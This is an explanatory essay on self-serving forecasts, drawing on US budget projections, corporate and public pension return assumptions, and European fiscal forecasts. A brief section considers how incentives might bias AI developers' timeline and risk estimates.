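# Forecasts by those who gain from optimism, and what they imply for AI developers' own risk and timeline estimates

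## What makes a forecast self-serving?

A forecast is self-serving if its author gains when other people believe it. Finance ministers make such forecasts when they present a budget, pension sponsors when they state what their investments will earn, and founders when they raise money. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also make them when they predict how soon their systems will reach some ability and how much harm those systems might do. The term covers both sincere and dishonest forecasts because it depends on what the author stands to gain, not on what the author believes.

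Government budgets supply much of the evidence on such forecasts, because governments publish the forecast and later the outcome. In early 2001 the White House projected large federal surpluses over the next ten years. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, puts the total at nearly $5 trillion and calls the claim a major factor in persuading Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The outgoing Clinton administration projected $4.996 trillion in January, according to Winters (2001), in *Uncertainty in Budget Projections*. The incoming Bush administration used $5.6 trillion in the White House's *Overview of the President's 10-Year Budget Plan* and proposed to return $1.6 trillion of it through tax cuts. From 2002 on, the government ran a deficit every year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget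 projections for Congress, had also projected a $5.6 trillion surplus. CBO (2011) estimated that the decade would end with a cumulative deficit of $6.2 trillion, a difference of $11.8 trillion from that projection.

Most of that swing came from later legislation, not from optimistic forecasting. CBO attributed about $8.5 trillion of it to laws that Congress passed after the projections, including the tax cuts that the projected surplus had helped to justify. It attributed only about $3.3 trillion to economic and technical assumptions, and warned that the split is very rough. The original figures were also baselines, which estimate what happens if current law stays as it is. And CBO projected a bigger surplus than the Clinton White House did, even though it had no tax cut to promote.

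### One miss and a run of misses

Forecast error means the forecast minus the outcome. Forecast bias means an average error that stays away from zero over many forecasts. (Some economists subtract the other way round, which flips every sign.) Suppose a finance ministry forecasts economic growth, in percent, five years running:

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
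| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |

An observer can learn almost nothing about bias from the first year, since even an unbiased ministry forecasts too high about half the time. After five years, the average error is +1.0 and every forecast has been too high. If high and low misses were equally likely and independent, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of five high misses in a row. If the misses in years 2, 4 and 5 had been equally large but low, the average error would be zero, and the ministry would be just as inaccurate but unbiased.

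The figure of one in 32 somewhat overstates the case, because real misses are related. A single slump can spoil several years of forecasts. The ten projected surpluses that never appeared after 2001 all came from one projection, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent misses. An earlier miss went the other way. In January 1992 CBO projected a $322 billion deficit for 2000, but Winters records an actual surplus of $236 billion. The Bush administration relied on this sort of history when it argued that "a larger, not smaller, surplus" lay ahead. Revenue from 1996 to 2000 had exceeded the January 1995 projections by roughly $850 billion.

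The size of a miss is also a poor guide to whether a forecast is self-serving. CBO's June 2024 projection of federal revenue for 2025 was $334 billion too low. That was 6 percent of revenue, and CBO (2026) reports that its comparable projections since 1983 have missed by about 6 percent on average, ignoring the direction of the miss.

A forecast can also be biased without benefiting anyone. According to CBO (2023), most of the agency's forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation have average errors close to zero, but its forecasts of interest rates and wage growth have run too high. CBO has no obvious gain from forecasting high interest rates, which make the government's debt look more expensive.

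### Four sources of the same rosy number

Consistently optimistic forecasts are evidence of bias, but they don't show that the bias is deliberate, because a forecaster who sincerely believes in a rosy future will err just as consistently as a liar. Critics' first explanation is nevertheless deliberate misstatement, in which the forecaster has a realistic number and publishes a more favorable one. A commentary in The Forward, for example, argued that the bias in the Bush administration's budgets had been so consistent that "one must assume that the strategy was deliberate".

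A forecaster who sincerely believes a self-serving forecast is engaging in wishful thinking. Frankel finds that official budget forecasts in many countries tend to be too optimistic, especially when they look further ahead, and suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. That may be right, but dishonesty could also explain the pattern, since a minister may well have left office by the time anyone can check a three-year forecast.

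Selection can make forecasts look too optimistic even when the forecasters are neither dishonest nor hopeful. Suppose five road projects are each truly worth 100, and their forecasts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The forecasts are right on average, but a government that funds the two most promising projects will expect an average of 115 and get 100. If it funds only the top project, it will expect 120 and still get 100. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove that whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead, the forecasts for the chosen projects will look too optimistic, even if those for the whole pool were unbiased, and that a stricter cutoff makes this worse. They were answering Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large infrastructure projects, who had argued that persistent cost overruns must reflect intentional misrepresentation by promoters.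 Eliasson and Fosgerau agree that there is substantial evidence of deception, but argue that a pattern of overruns can't prove it. The same reasoning applies to people. Those who expect a technology to arrive quickly are more likely to found a company to build it, and the most hopeful founders may win the funding, so outsiders hear forecasts from a group already selected for optimism.

The last source is a shared model that misleads everyone who uses it, whatever they stand to gain. In 2001 both official budget offices had to assume that policy would not change. The Los Angeles Times, in *Projected Surplus Supports Tax Cut, Bush Says*, gave that assumption virtually no chance of holding. Winters also cites the economists Alan Auerbach and William Gale, who complained in 1999 that the surplus projections treated a recent jump in tax revenue as largely permanent.

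The best clue to which explanation applies is whether the bias grows with the author's stake. It should grow if the cause is misstatement or wishful thinking. If forecasters share a flawed model, those with nothing to gain make the same mistake, and if the cause is selection alone, the bias depends on how many candidates the chooser turned away. Europe around the launch of the euro provides a rough test, because membership came with limits on deficits. Frankel reports from earlier studies that several governments seeking entry published optimistic budget forecasts, while Britain and Sweden, which were not trying to join, tended to overestimate their deficits. This evidence is only suggestive, since Finland joined and was cautious anyway, and in Frankel's own data British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of national income.

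A cleaner comparison follows the same forecaster as its stake changes, as happens when an election approaches. Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, studied deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that elections made governments' forecasts more optimistic. They also found an election effect in forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, though neither body stands for election. Their explanation is that governments know things about tax receipts and spending plans that outsiders do not, so outside forecasters rely on the governments' numbers and absorb some of their bias. A disinterested forecaster's agreement with an interested one may therefore be weaker evidence of the interested party's honesty than it seems.

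The stake test does not distinguish forecasters who are lying from those who believe their forecasts. That requires evidence of what they privately expect, such as an internal memo with a lower figure or a quiet bet against the published forecast, which outsiders rarely see. Correcting the forecast doesn't require this evidence, since the correction is the same size either way. Designing a remedy does, because a penalty for lying will have little effect on forecasters who believe what they publish.

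### When bias is the rational choice

So far bias has looked like a fault, either of character or of method. But this assumes that a miss of a given size costs the forecaster the same in either direction, and often it doesn't. Economists call this asymmetric loss, "loss" being the cost of an error to whoever makes the forecast. An invented example:

- Each unit of forecasting too low costs the author 3; each unit of forecasting too high costs 1.
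- Revenue is equally likely to land anywhere from 90 to 110: forecasting 100 costs the author 10 on average, and forecasting 105 costs 7.5.

The forecast with the lowest expected cost is 105, which has an average error of +5, and the author knows it is too high. Raising the forecast by one unit saves 3 if revenue turns out higher than the forecast and wastes 1 if it turns out lower, so each increase lowers the expected cost until a lower outcome is three times as likely as a higher one. That point is the 75th percentile. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, a 2018 paper on call centres, gives the general rule that when costs rise in proportion to the miss, the best forecast is a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. This is good management in a call centre, because the manager who sets the forecast also knows why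 it runs high. It becomes a problem when the author uses the 75th percentile and readers take it for the median.

Differences in the cost of high and low errors may explain much of the bias in real forecasts. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of American economic growth, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Ninety of them had guessed too low on average. Close to 30 percent failed the standard test of rationality, which treats high and low errors as equally costly. Allowing for modestly unequal costs reduced the failure rate to about 5 percent, roughly what chance alone would produce. Elliott and colleagues caution that their test has little power with so few forecasts per person, so some irrational forecasters probably passed. Still, the standard test cannot distinguish poor reasoning from sound reasoning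 about unequal costs.

Self-interest can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Merola and Pérez point out that a government may want a pessimistic budget forecast as a safety margin, so that it still meets its target if it spends more than planned. Canada may be an example. Its government overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, and Frankel mentions the suggestion that it did so to lower the risk of missing a balanced-budget target.

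An honest forecaster may also have reason to accept bias when the forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster who dislikes high and low errors equally. Central bank staff forecast inflation, the policymaker sets interest rates in response, and those rates affect inflation. If the staff know exactly how strongly the policymaker will react, they can allow for the reaction and stay unbiased. If they don't, a forecast that calls for a strong reaction also makes the outcome more uncertain, so the staff do better to moderate the forecast, accepting some bias in return for less variance. Budget projections can also affect what they predict. The surplus projections of 2001 helped to pass tax cuts that reduced the surplus, and Winters suggests that the deficit projections of the late 1990s may have helped to end the deficits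 by encouraging restraint.

### Timelines and risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers of advanced AI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with them. Governments and investors rely on these companies' estimates because the developers can test models that nobody outside has seen, and they know their own plans. The European Commission relies on finance ministries for much the same reason.

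A timeline estimate is a forecast of when AI will gain a specified ability, such as doing a software engineer's job unaided. A risk estimate gives the likelihood of serious harm from an AI system, either as a probability or as a verbal rating such as "low".

Optimism in a budget forecast means predicting more money, but in AI forecasts it means a different error for each kind of estimate. Optimism about progress produces short-timeline bias, a tendency to expect abilities too soon. If a developer forecasts an ability for 2028 and it arrives in 2031, the error is minus three years. Optimism about safety produces low-risk bias, a tendency to state a lower chance of harm than the evidence supports. A developer could have either bias without the other. The two can even conflict, since an early date leaves less time to prepare and is therefore bad news to a person who worries about harm.

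Risk estimates are also much harder to score. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 2 percent, a critic puts it at 20 percent, and none occurs. The developer gave that outcome a 98 percent chance and the critic gave it 80 percent, so the year is only weak evidence that the developer's estimate was better. A run of bad outcomes would provide stronger evidence about whose estimates are better, but nobody wants that to happen.

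Self-interest could push a developer's timeline or risk estimate in either direction. A company raising money may gain from forecasting an early date, while one fending off new rules may prefer a late one. Suppose a developer says an ability will arrive in 2029, and an outsider who suspects a bias toward short timelines moves the date to 2032. If the developer's forecast was in fact biased late and the ability arrives in 2027, the correction increases the error from two years to five. Similarly, doubling a stated 2 percent risk makes the estimate worse if the developer had exaggerated the danger to make its product sound powerful.

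## How do pension sponsors set rosy returns, and what reined them in?

The stake test works best on forecasters who all make the same kind of forecast but gain different amounts from it. American companies with traditional pension plans nearly fit this description. Each company promises its workers a set income in retirement, invests money in a fund to pay for it, and states each year what it expects the fund to earn over the long run. This assumed return goes into the company's reported profit, so an outsider can work out how much each company gains by raising it.

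### How an assumption becomes profit

A pension plan costs a company money in two main ways each year. Workers earn new pension rights, and the payments already promised come a year closer, which raises their present value. The company subtracts its pension fund's income from these costs. Under American accounting rules dating from 1985, that income is the assumed return multiplied by the fund's value, whatever the fund actually earned. This keeps stock market swings out of reported profit.

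Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh (2004), in *Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Investment Decisions*, imagine a firm with $100 of operating assets that earn 4 percent, or $4, and a pension fund of $20. If the firm raises its assumed return from 10 to 11 percent, the fund's assumed income rises from $2.00 to $2.20. The extra $0.20 adds 5 percent to the firm's $4 of operating income, although neither the business nor the fund has changed.

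If the fund earns less than assumed, the shortfall reduces profit only slowly. At the time of the study, the difference between assumed and actual returns went into an account outside the balance sheet. A company could ignore this account until it passed 10 percent of the pensions it owed, and could then spread the excess over its workers' remaining years of service. Suppose the firm in the example owes $20 in pensions and its fund earns 6 percent instead of 11. It falls short by about $1 a year, so it can go two years before any of the shortfall reduces its profit. The manager faces asymmetric loss, because a cautious assumption lowers profit at once, while a rosy one may not lower it until someone else is in charge.

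A higher assumed return adds more to reported income when the pension fund is large relative to the business. At the median company in the study, the fund was worth 72 percent of a year's operating income, and raising the assumed return from 7 to 10 percent would have increased reported income by about 2 percent. At the 90th percentile, the fund was worth three times operating income, and the same change would have added almost 9 percent. At the 10th percentile, the change would have added 0.2 percent.

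### Who assumed the most, and when

Bergstresser and colleagues collected 19,325 yearly observations on 3,247 sponsors between 1991 and 2002. Companies at the 90th percentile of pension fund size relative to operating income assumed returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than companies at the 10th. This ratio should have made little difference if companies were simply estimating what their funds would earn. The pattern held among companies in the same industry and year. It also held when the researchers measured the pensions owed instead of the fund's assets, which matters because a fund that has just done well is larger and may also give its sponsor an honest reason to expect higher returns.

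Companies also assumed returns about 30 basis points higher in years when they bought another company, which is when a high share price is especially useful. They assumed about 12 basis points more in years when their chief executives exercised stock options. The published version, *Earnings Manipulation, Pension Assumptions, and Managerial Investment Decisions* (Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh, 2006), adds that companies close to an important earnings threshold also assumed higher returns.

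The acquisition result is weaker than it first appears, because most of the 30-basis-point gap is between companies that make acquisitions and companies that don't. When the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, the increase shrank to about 6 basis points for a company at the 75th percentile of the fund-to-income ratio, and nearly vanished at the 25th. Companies usually change the assumption in steps of 25 basis points, so an average increase of 6 is equivalent to about one extra step for every four acquisitions. Companies that paid for acquisitions with their own shares didn't stand out either, although they had the most to gain from a high share price. Bergstresser and colleagues attribute this partly to crude data on how companies financed their deals.

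IBM, for example, raised the assumed return on its pension fund from 9.25 to 9.5 percent in 1997 and to 10 percent in 2000, a year in which the fund lost 3 percent and bond yields fell. The two increases accounted for nearly 5 percent of IBM's pre-tax income in both 2000 and 2001. Reported pre-tax income grew by 6.7 percent a year from 1995 to 2001, but would have grown by 5.6 percent without them. IBM cut the assumption to 9.5 percent in 2002, after its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, had left.

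High assumptions can have innocent causes, and the study tested several. Funds with more stocks should expect higher returns, and companies with 10 percentage points more in stocks assumed returns about 8.5 basis points higher. Managers may also project recent returns into the future, and the study found some sign of this. Neither factor changed the acquisition result. Optimism was harder to rule out because nobody can observe a chief executive's temperament. The researchers instead used the size of option grants relative to salary, on the theory that optimistic executives take more of their pay in options. Controlling for this halved the gap between acquirers and other companies but did not change the smaller within-company effect, so temperament may well explain part of the 30 basis points.

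The study also contains a hint about private expectations. Actuaries (specialists in estimating long-term financial risks) chose a separate assumed return, which investors did not see, for the federal rules on how much a company must put into its fund. People in the industry told the researchers that this figure tended to be lower than the one in the company's accounts. That is hearsay, and the actuaries may have had their own reasons for caution. But sincere optimism alone does not easily explain two different long-run forecasts for one fund.

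The median company assumed a 9 percent annual return on its pension assets in every year from 1991 to 2001, while the yield on government bonds fell. Bergstresser and colleagues calculate that by 2002 a fund with 40 percent in stocks and the rest in bonds would have needed almost 16 percent a year from its stocks to earn 9 percent overall. The average company fund held more in stocks, about 65 percent in 2000, which lowers the required return on stocks to roughly 11.5 percent. That is still well above the 9.1 percent that finance and economics professors expected in a 2001 survey.

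A company can also defend a high assumption by changing what the fund owns. Bergstresser and colleagues estimate that a 25-basis-point increase in the assumed return went with about 5 percentage points more of the fund in stocks. The arithmetic is plausible, because if stocks earn 5 percentage points a year more than bonds, moving 5 percent of the fund from bonds to stocks raises its expected return by 25 basis points. To test whether the assumption was driving the investments or the reverse, they used only the part of the assumption that acquisitions could predict. This works if acquisitions affect a fund's investments solely through the assumed return, but bold managers might be more inclined to buy both companies and stocks. The simple correlation is also much weaker, at 1 to 1.5 percentage points of stocks for every 25 basis points, so the direction of the effect is more believable than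 its size.

### When the same number shrinks the debt

State and local governments in the United States also run pension funds, and accounting rules require them to use the assumed return as the discount rate on the pensions they owe as well. Suppose a city must pay a retired firefighter $100 in 20 years. At 7 percent the debt is worth about $26 today, and at 5 percent about $38. If the city has $26 in its fund, it can call the pension fully funded at the higher rate but only 69 percent funded at the lower one. A higher assumed return therefore means a smaller reported debt and a smaller contribution from this year's budget.

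Since 2014 these plans have had to publish the return they expect from each kind of investment. Andonov and Rauh (2021), in *The Return Expectations of Public Pension Funds*, used the disclosures of 228 plans to study where the expectations come from. Differences in what the funds held explained only 27 percent of the variation. Past performance explained a good deal more. A fund expected to earn 30 basis points more in future for each percentage point by which its return over the previous ten years had beaten other funds'.

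That would be reasonable if some funds were lastingly better at investing. But funds that did well one year tended to do well only the next year, and after that the advantage disappeared or even reversed. The link between past returns and expectations was also stronger where the head of investments had been in the job longer and had lived through the good years personally. Andonov and Rauh conclude that the funds put too much weight on their own experience. This looks more like sincere error than misstatement, and the funds acted on it by planning to hold more risky assets. (Acting on a forecast is only moderate evidence of sincerity, given that companies may have bought stocks to justify theirs.)

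Sponsors with more to gain from optimism also expected higher returns. For every year's worth of government revenue by which a plan was underfunded, its expected return was 16 basis points higher. Most of the increase came from higher inflation forecasts, and little from higher forecasts of returns after inflation. Raising the inflation forecast is a convenient way to be optimistic, since it raises the expected return on every investment without any claim about the fund managers' skill. Past returns still had an effect after the researchers allowed for underfunding, so the two sources of optimism seem to be separate.

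Boards often had a more optimistic number available than the one they chose. In an earlier version of the research, *The Return Expectations of Institutional Investors*, Andonov and Rauh (2018) found that the return a plan's investment staff expected was higher than the discount rate its board set in 65 percent of cases and lower in 16 percent. Some of that difference comes from how plans calculate averages, but most of it appears to be real.

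### Two ways to price a promise

Many economists object to this use of the assumed return even when the forecast is honest. The city owes its firefighter $100 whether the stock market rises or falls, so they think the discount rate should reflect how safe the promise is, which means using something like the yield on high-quality bonds. If two cities owe identical pensions, but one fund holds bonds and the other holds stocks, the city with stocks reports a smaller debt under the government rules. The other city could shrink its reported debt overnight by selling its bonds and buying stocks. According to *How Accounting Rules Create Perverse Risk-Taking Incentives for US Public Pension Funds*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, 98 percent of economists in one survey agreed that public plans understate what they owe by using high discount rates.

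The plans and their allies reply that the figure is for budgeting. The National Institute on Retirement Security (NIRS), a research group that favors traditional pensions, makes their case in *What the Low-Default-Risk Obligation Measure (LDROM) Is… And What It Is Not*. Public plans hold stocks, bonds, real estate and private companies, and none has announced a plan to hold only bonds. A city that set contributions as if its fund held only bonds would expect to collect more than it needed, at the expense of today's taxpayers. Bond yields also fluctuate from year to year, so a debt calculated from them does too. NIRS also argues that a plan's health depends on the resources of the government behind it, which neither discount rate reflects.

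Discounting at the bond rate gives a rough price for making the pension promise safe, while discounting at the assumed return gives the amount that would be enough if the investments performed as expected. The plans have a good case for budgeting with the second figure, but it describes the debt poorly because even an unbiased forecast leaves a substantial chance that the money will run short. NASRA's *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024), from an association of state retirement administrators, acknowledges that a long-term shortfall in returns means higher contributions, lower benefits or both. The economists' objection would apply even if the forecast were unbiased, so accepting it would not by itself show that the plans are too optimistic.

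Judged by recent results, sponsors' return assumptions haven't been rosy. The latest figures come from Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026*, which covers 253 public plans, and Milliman's *2026 Corporate Pension Funding Study*, which covers the 100 publicly traded American companies with the largest pension funds.

| Plans | Assumed return | Latest yearly return | Longer-run yearly return |
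|---|---|---|---|
| State and local governments, 2026 | 6.9% | 9.4% (estimate) | 8.7% over 10 years |
| Large companies, 2025 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 5.9% over 20 years |

The forecast error for public plans in 2026 is about minus 2.5 percentage points, and their returns have beaten the assumption four years in a row. The ten-year average return depends on the dates and plans included. NCPERS's *Public Retirement Systems Study* (2026), from another association of public plans, gives 7.5 percent for plans whose financial years ended in the first half of 2025. Both averages were above 6.9 percent. Even so, Equable Institute estimates that the plans are still $1.13 trillion short, and lists disappointing returns and later cuts to overly high assumptions among the main causes.

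Companies have lowered their assumed returns much further. The average in Milliman's study was 9.37 percent in 2000, when all but two companies assumed more than 8 percent. In 2025 only eight assumed 8 percent or more. Company funds earned 5.9 percent a year over 20 years, which makes the old assumptions look far too optimistic, but part of the gap arose because companies cut their share of stocks from about 62 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in 2025. Falling interest rates also pulled the assumptions down, and the assumptions have risen slightly since 2023 as bond yields recovered. New accounting rules therefore explain only part of the decline.

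### Publishing what the fund holds

An outsider who wants to check an assumed return needs to know what the fund owns. Eight percent may be reasonable for a fund full of stocks but far too high for one full of government bonds. In 1985 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies, told companies to base the assumption on their pension investments. But it only suggested that they publish what those investments were, and very few did. In 2003 a new FASB rule, SFAS 132R, required them to disclose the percentages held in stocks, bonds, real estate and other assets.

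Chuk (2013), in *Economic Consequences of Mandated Accounting Disclosures*, studied companies whose assumed returns had been too high for the investments their pension funds held. Once they had to disclose those investments, the companies cut the assumption, moved money into riskier investments, or did both. Either response closes the gap that outsiders could now see. But a company that only moves into riskier investments keeps its rosy assumption, and its workers and shareholders bear more risk because of a rule meant to improve a forecast. An auditor who only checked whether the assumption matched the investments would accept either response.

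Companies could also comply without revealing much. Citigroup put 15 percent of its pension fund under "other investments" in 2003 and 40 percent in 2006, when that was the largest category, without explaining what it contained. In 2008 the FASB required a finer breakdown. Anantharaman and Chuk (2017), in *Standards or incentives*, compared 111 American companies before and after the change with 111 similar Canadian companies that the rule did not cover. The American companies' average number of categories rose from 3.3 to 7.6, but over the same year the share of their assets with labels that gave any indication of risk fell from 97 to 88 percent. Companies had started to use names such as "master trusts" and "commingled funds", which describe a legal structure and could cover almost any asset.

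Some companies may just have been following the FASB's list of examples, which included investment funds broken down by type. But an international rule with a nearly identical list had a different result.

### Taking the forecast out of profit

That international rule was the 2011 revision of IAS 19, the pension standard that many countries outside the United States use. Besides requiring a finer breakdown, it abolished the assumed return as a separate estimate. A company must now credit its fund with the yield on high-quality corporate bonds, whatever the fund holds. In the year before the change, the average Canadian company in one sample assumed a 6.1 percent return, while the bond-based rate was 4.5 percent. On a fund of $20, the yearly credit would drop from $1.22 to about $0.91, and buying more stocks would no longer raise it.

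Anantharaman and Chuk repeated their comparison for this change, with the Canadians now under the new rule and the Americans outside it. The Canadian companies went from 3.1 categories to 5.1, a smaller increase than the American one, but the share of assets with informative labels rose slightly, from 96.5 to 97.7 percent. They argue that a company with no assumed return to defend has no reason to keep its investments obscure. The Canadians had little room to improve their labeling, so the stronger evidence is the contrast with the Americans, whose labeling started at almost the same level and got worse.

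The change also affected how pension funds were invested. A draft of *The economic consequences of accounting standards* (Anantharaman and Chuk, 2015) found that the average Canadian company cut the share of stocks in its pension fund from 54.7 to 50.9 percent in the first year, while matched American companies stayed at about 50 percent. After allowing for other differences, the reduction was 4.1 percentage points. It came from companies whose pension funds were large relative to their income. These companies had gained the most from assuming high returns. The Canadian Bankers Association had predicted something similar when it complained that the proposed method "provides less incentive to hold an appropriate mix of higher yielding assets".

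The study covers only one year on each side of the change, and it can't show whether the new mix was better. A fund with fewer stocks is safer but will probably earn less, so the company may have to pay in more or close the plan to new workers. The accounts also lose information, because a fund that holds only stocks and one that holds only bonds now report the same income if they are the same size.

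American companies still count the assumed return in net income, but a 2017 rule change made them leave it out of operating income, the profit from a company's ordinary business. In *Drawing the line*, Anantharaman, Chuk and Kamath (2026) give the example of a company with $35 of new pension rights to pay for, $130 of other pension costs and $120 of assumed income from its fund. Under the old rule, the company subtracted the net cost of $45 from operating income. Now it subtracts $35 there and the other $10 further down the income statement. If it raises its assumed income by $5, its net income improves as much as it did under the old rule, but its operating income stays the same.

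This change gave readers no new information, since companies already published every component in the notes to their accounts. Even so, American companies cut their risky pension investments by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to Canadian ones. The reduction was larger where analysts forecast operating income. Among the American companies, it was also large where executives' pay depended on operating income. This is good evidence that the accounting gain had encouraged companies to hold risky assets. It doesn't prove that their assumed returns were false, because a high assumed return may be justified for a fund with a lot of stocks.

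None of these studies shows that companies became better forecasters. Abolishing the return assumption in the accounts works because it makes the forecast unnecessary, which is possible only where a market price can replace it. Regulators had already done this with the discount rate that companies apply to the pensions they owe. In 1993 the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, ruled that companies should base this rate on an index of high-quality bond yields. Bergstresser and colleagues report that companies' discount rates clustered much more tightly afterward.

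### A prescribed number beside the plan's own

For public plans, the professional standard-setters for American actuaries chose a gentler remedy. Plans still calculate their debt from their assumed return, but since 2023 their actuaries have also had to publish the low-default-risk obligation measure, which values the same promises using the yields on high-quality bonds. A plan can't reduce this second figure by assuming higher returns or buying riskier assets. Buck, a pensions consultancy, quotes the standard-setters as saying that the measure gives a fuller picture of a plan's funding and of how secure its members' benefits are. They added that they did not intend it as the "right" measure of the debt.

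The two figures are far apart for the pension plan for Los Angeles firefighters and police officers (LAFPP). LAFPP's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) puts the pensions owed in June 2024 at $27.6 billion by the plan's own method and $41.9 billion, or 52 percent more, by the prescribed one. The report says the $14.3 billion difference "can be thought of as representing the expected savings" from a diversified portfolio. It could also be read as a warning about how much depends on the investments doing well.

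The wording closely follows a template that NIRS (2023) had published for plans to use, in which the gap "can be thought of as representing the expected taxpayer savings". The template also includes a caveat that returns may differ from expectations. It is part of a toolkit that NCPERS, a large association of public plans, also distributes as the *ASOP 4 Toolkit*, so that plans can help policymakers "avoid misunderstandings" about the new figure.

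Calling the gap an expected saving is defensible, because if stocks earn more than bonds over the coming decades, as most investors expect, taxpayers will pay less than they would with a fund full of bonds. But taxpayers also bear the risk that the saving never arrives, and calling the whole gap a saving leaves out the price of that risk. It also relies on the forecast that the second figure was meant to exclude. For the firefighter's $100, suppose that bonds yield 5 percent. A city that assumes a 7 percent return reports a debt of $26 against a prescribed $38 and can claim an expected saving of about $12. If it becomes more optimistic and assumes 8 percent, its own figure falls to $21 and the supposed saving grows to about $16.

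The standard requires a commentary to help readers understand the second figure, but lets the actuary decide what it should say. A stricter rule could require the commentary to state, for example, how much contributions would rise if the fund earned only the bond yield. Even without such a rule, publishing the figure lets anyone compare plans on a basis that none of them chose. It is less certain whether this changes the returns boards assume. Alaska's board kept its assumed return at 7.25 percent in June 2026, above the national average, according to the Alaska Division of Retirement and Benefits (2026).

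The gap between the two figures is also an imperfect measure of optimism, because even a plan with an unbiased forecast would have one. *2025 Public Pension Funding Study* (Sielman, 2026) provides a better measure by recalculating the debts of the 100 largest public plans using an outside actuary's estimate of what each fund will earn. Where that debt is larger than the plan's own figure, the difference reflects a disagreement about future returns, not the reward for taking risk. But readers must then trust the outside actuary's forecast.

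## Do independent budget forecasters cure official optimism?

Replacing a pension plan's forecast with an outside actuary's helps only if the outsider is less biased. Governments have also turned to outside forecasters. In 2000 Chile began asking panels of experts for two of the estimates behind its budget, and in 2010 Britain made a new independent body responsible for its entire official forecast. How well this works depends on whether official optimism comes mostly from self-interest or from mistakes that outsiders make too.

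### How rosy official budgets are

Frankel compared government forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table gives his average errors. A positive number means the forecast was too optimistic. The budget errors are shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Economic growth (percentage points) |
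|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Overly optimistic growth forecasts explain much of the optimism in budget forecasts, because tax revenue rises with growth. Frankel found that when growth was one percentage point higher than forecast, the budget balance was higher than forecast by about half a percent of GDP. A growth forecast 1.8 points too high would therefore account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5 percent of GDP error in budget forecasts three years ahead.

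Governments were also more optimistic in booms. For each percent the economy was above its long-run trend, their three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by an extra 0.3 percent of GDP. A minister who expects a boom to last sees little need to save the extra revenue. Frankel found signs of optimism in slumps as well, as if officials expected booms to last and slumps to end.

Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were exceptions, with budget forecasts that were too pessimistic on average. All three export commodities, but Frankel warns against generalizing to other commodity exporters, because only unusually open governments publish the forecasts he needed.

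Some of the bias may be innocent. A budget forecast is partly a plan, and the plan fails when politicians spend more than they agreed to. A finance ministry may expect this and still publish an ambitious target, hoping it will produce a better result than a realistic one would. Bad luck could also have contributed, because Frankel's data run to 2009 and include a severe recession that hardly anyone foresaw.

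Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, tested whether bad luck explained governments' errors by comparing official forecasts with private ones from around the same date. The recession surprised both groups. Two years ahead, governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic by 0.66 percent of GDP and private forecasts by 0.49 percent. The gap is statistically significant, so luck can't explain all of the governments' optimism, but the gap is only about a quarter of their error. For growth two years ahead, the errors were 1.15 and 0.99 percentage points, so an even smaller share was specific to governments. A government that had switched to private forecasts would still have made most of its error.

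### Forecasting a way under the limit

Countries that use the euro have agreed, under the Stability and Growth Pact, to keep their budget deficits at or below 3 percent of GDP. Suppose a member is heading for a deficit of 4 percent, and the European Commission, which polices the limit, issues a warning. The government can raise taxes or cut spending by 1 percent of GDP, which voters will notice at once, or it can raise its growth forecast by two percentage points. By Frankel's estimate of how growth affects the budget, the higher forecast lowers the projected deficit to 3 percent without any change in policy. If the deficit still turns out to be 4 percent, the government can issue another optimistic forecast.

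Greece came close to this pattern. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2 percent of GDP for the next year, below 1 percent for the year after, and then a surplus. The actual deficit was between 4 and 5 percent. Greek forecasts were also too optimistic in each of the next ten years, and the longest-range forecasts were the most optimistic.

Frankel and Schreger found that from 1999 to 2007 euro governments rarely forecast a deficit above 3 percent of GDP two years ahead, although the distribution of their actual deficits had no break at 3 percent. Private forecasts for euro countries had no break there either. Simple optimism does not explain this pattern, because it would have made the governments' forecasts too rosy at every level of deficit.

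Comparisons with countries outside the euro support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Frankel found that the optimistic bias in two-year budget forecasts was about 0.9 percent of GDP larger for euro members than for other countries, but the differences at one and three years could easily be chance. The extra optimism came mainly in booms. For each percent that output was above trend, euro members' two- and three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about another half a percent of GDP, roughly twice the figure for the whole sample. However, Frankel's equations include no separate term for booms in other countries, so they don't test this difference directly.

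To test whether the countries that joined the euro were already optimistic, Frankel checked their forecasts from the five years before they joined. He found inflated growth forecasts but no bias in the budget forecasts. Earlier studies that found optimistic budget forecasts in some of these countries also covered years after entry. Frankel's explanation is that admission depended on the deficit a country reported, not the one it predicted, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped it join.

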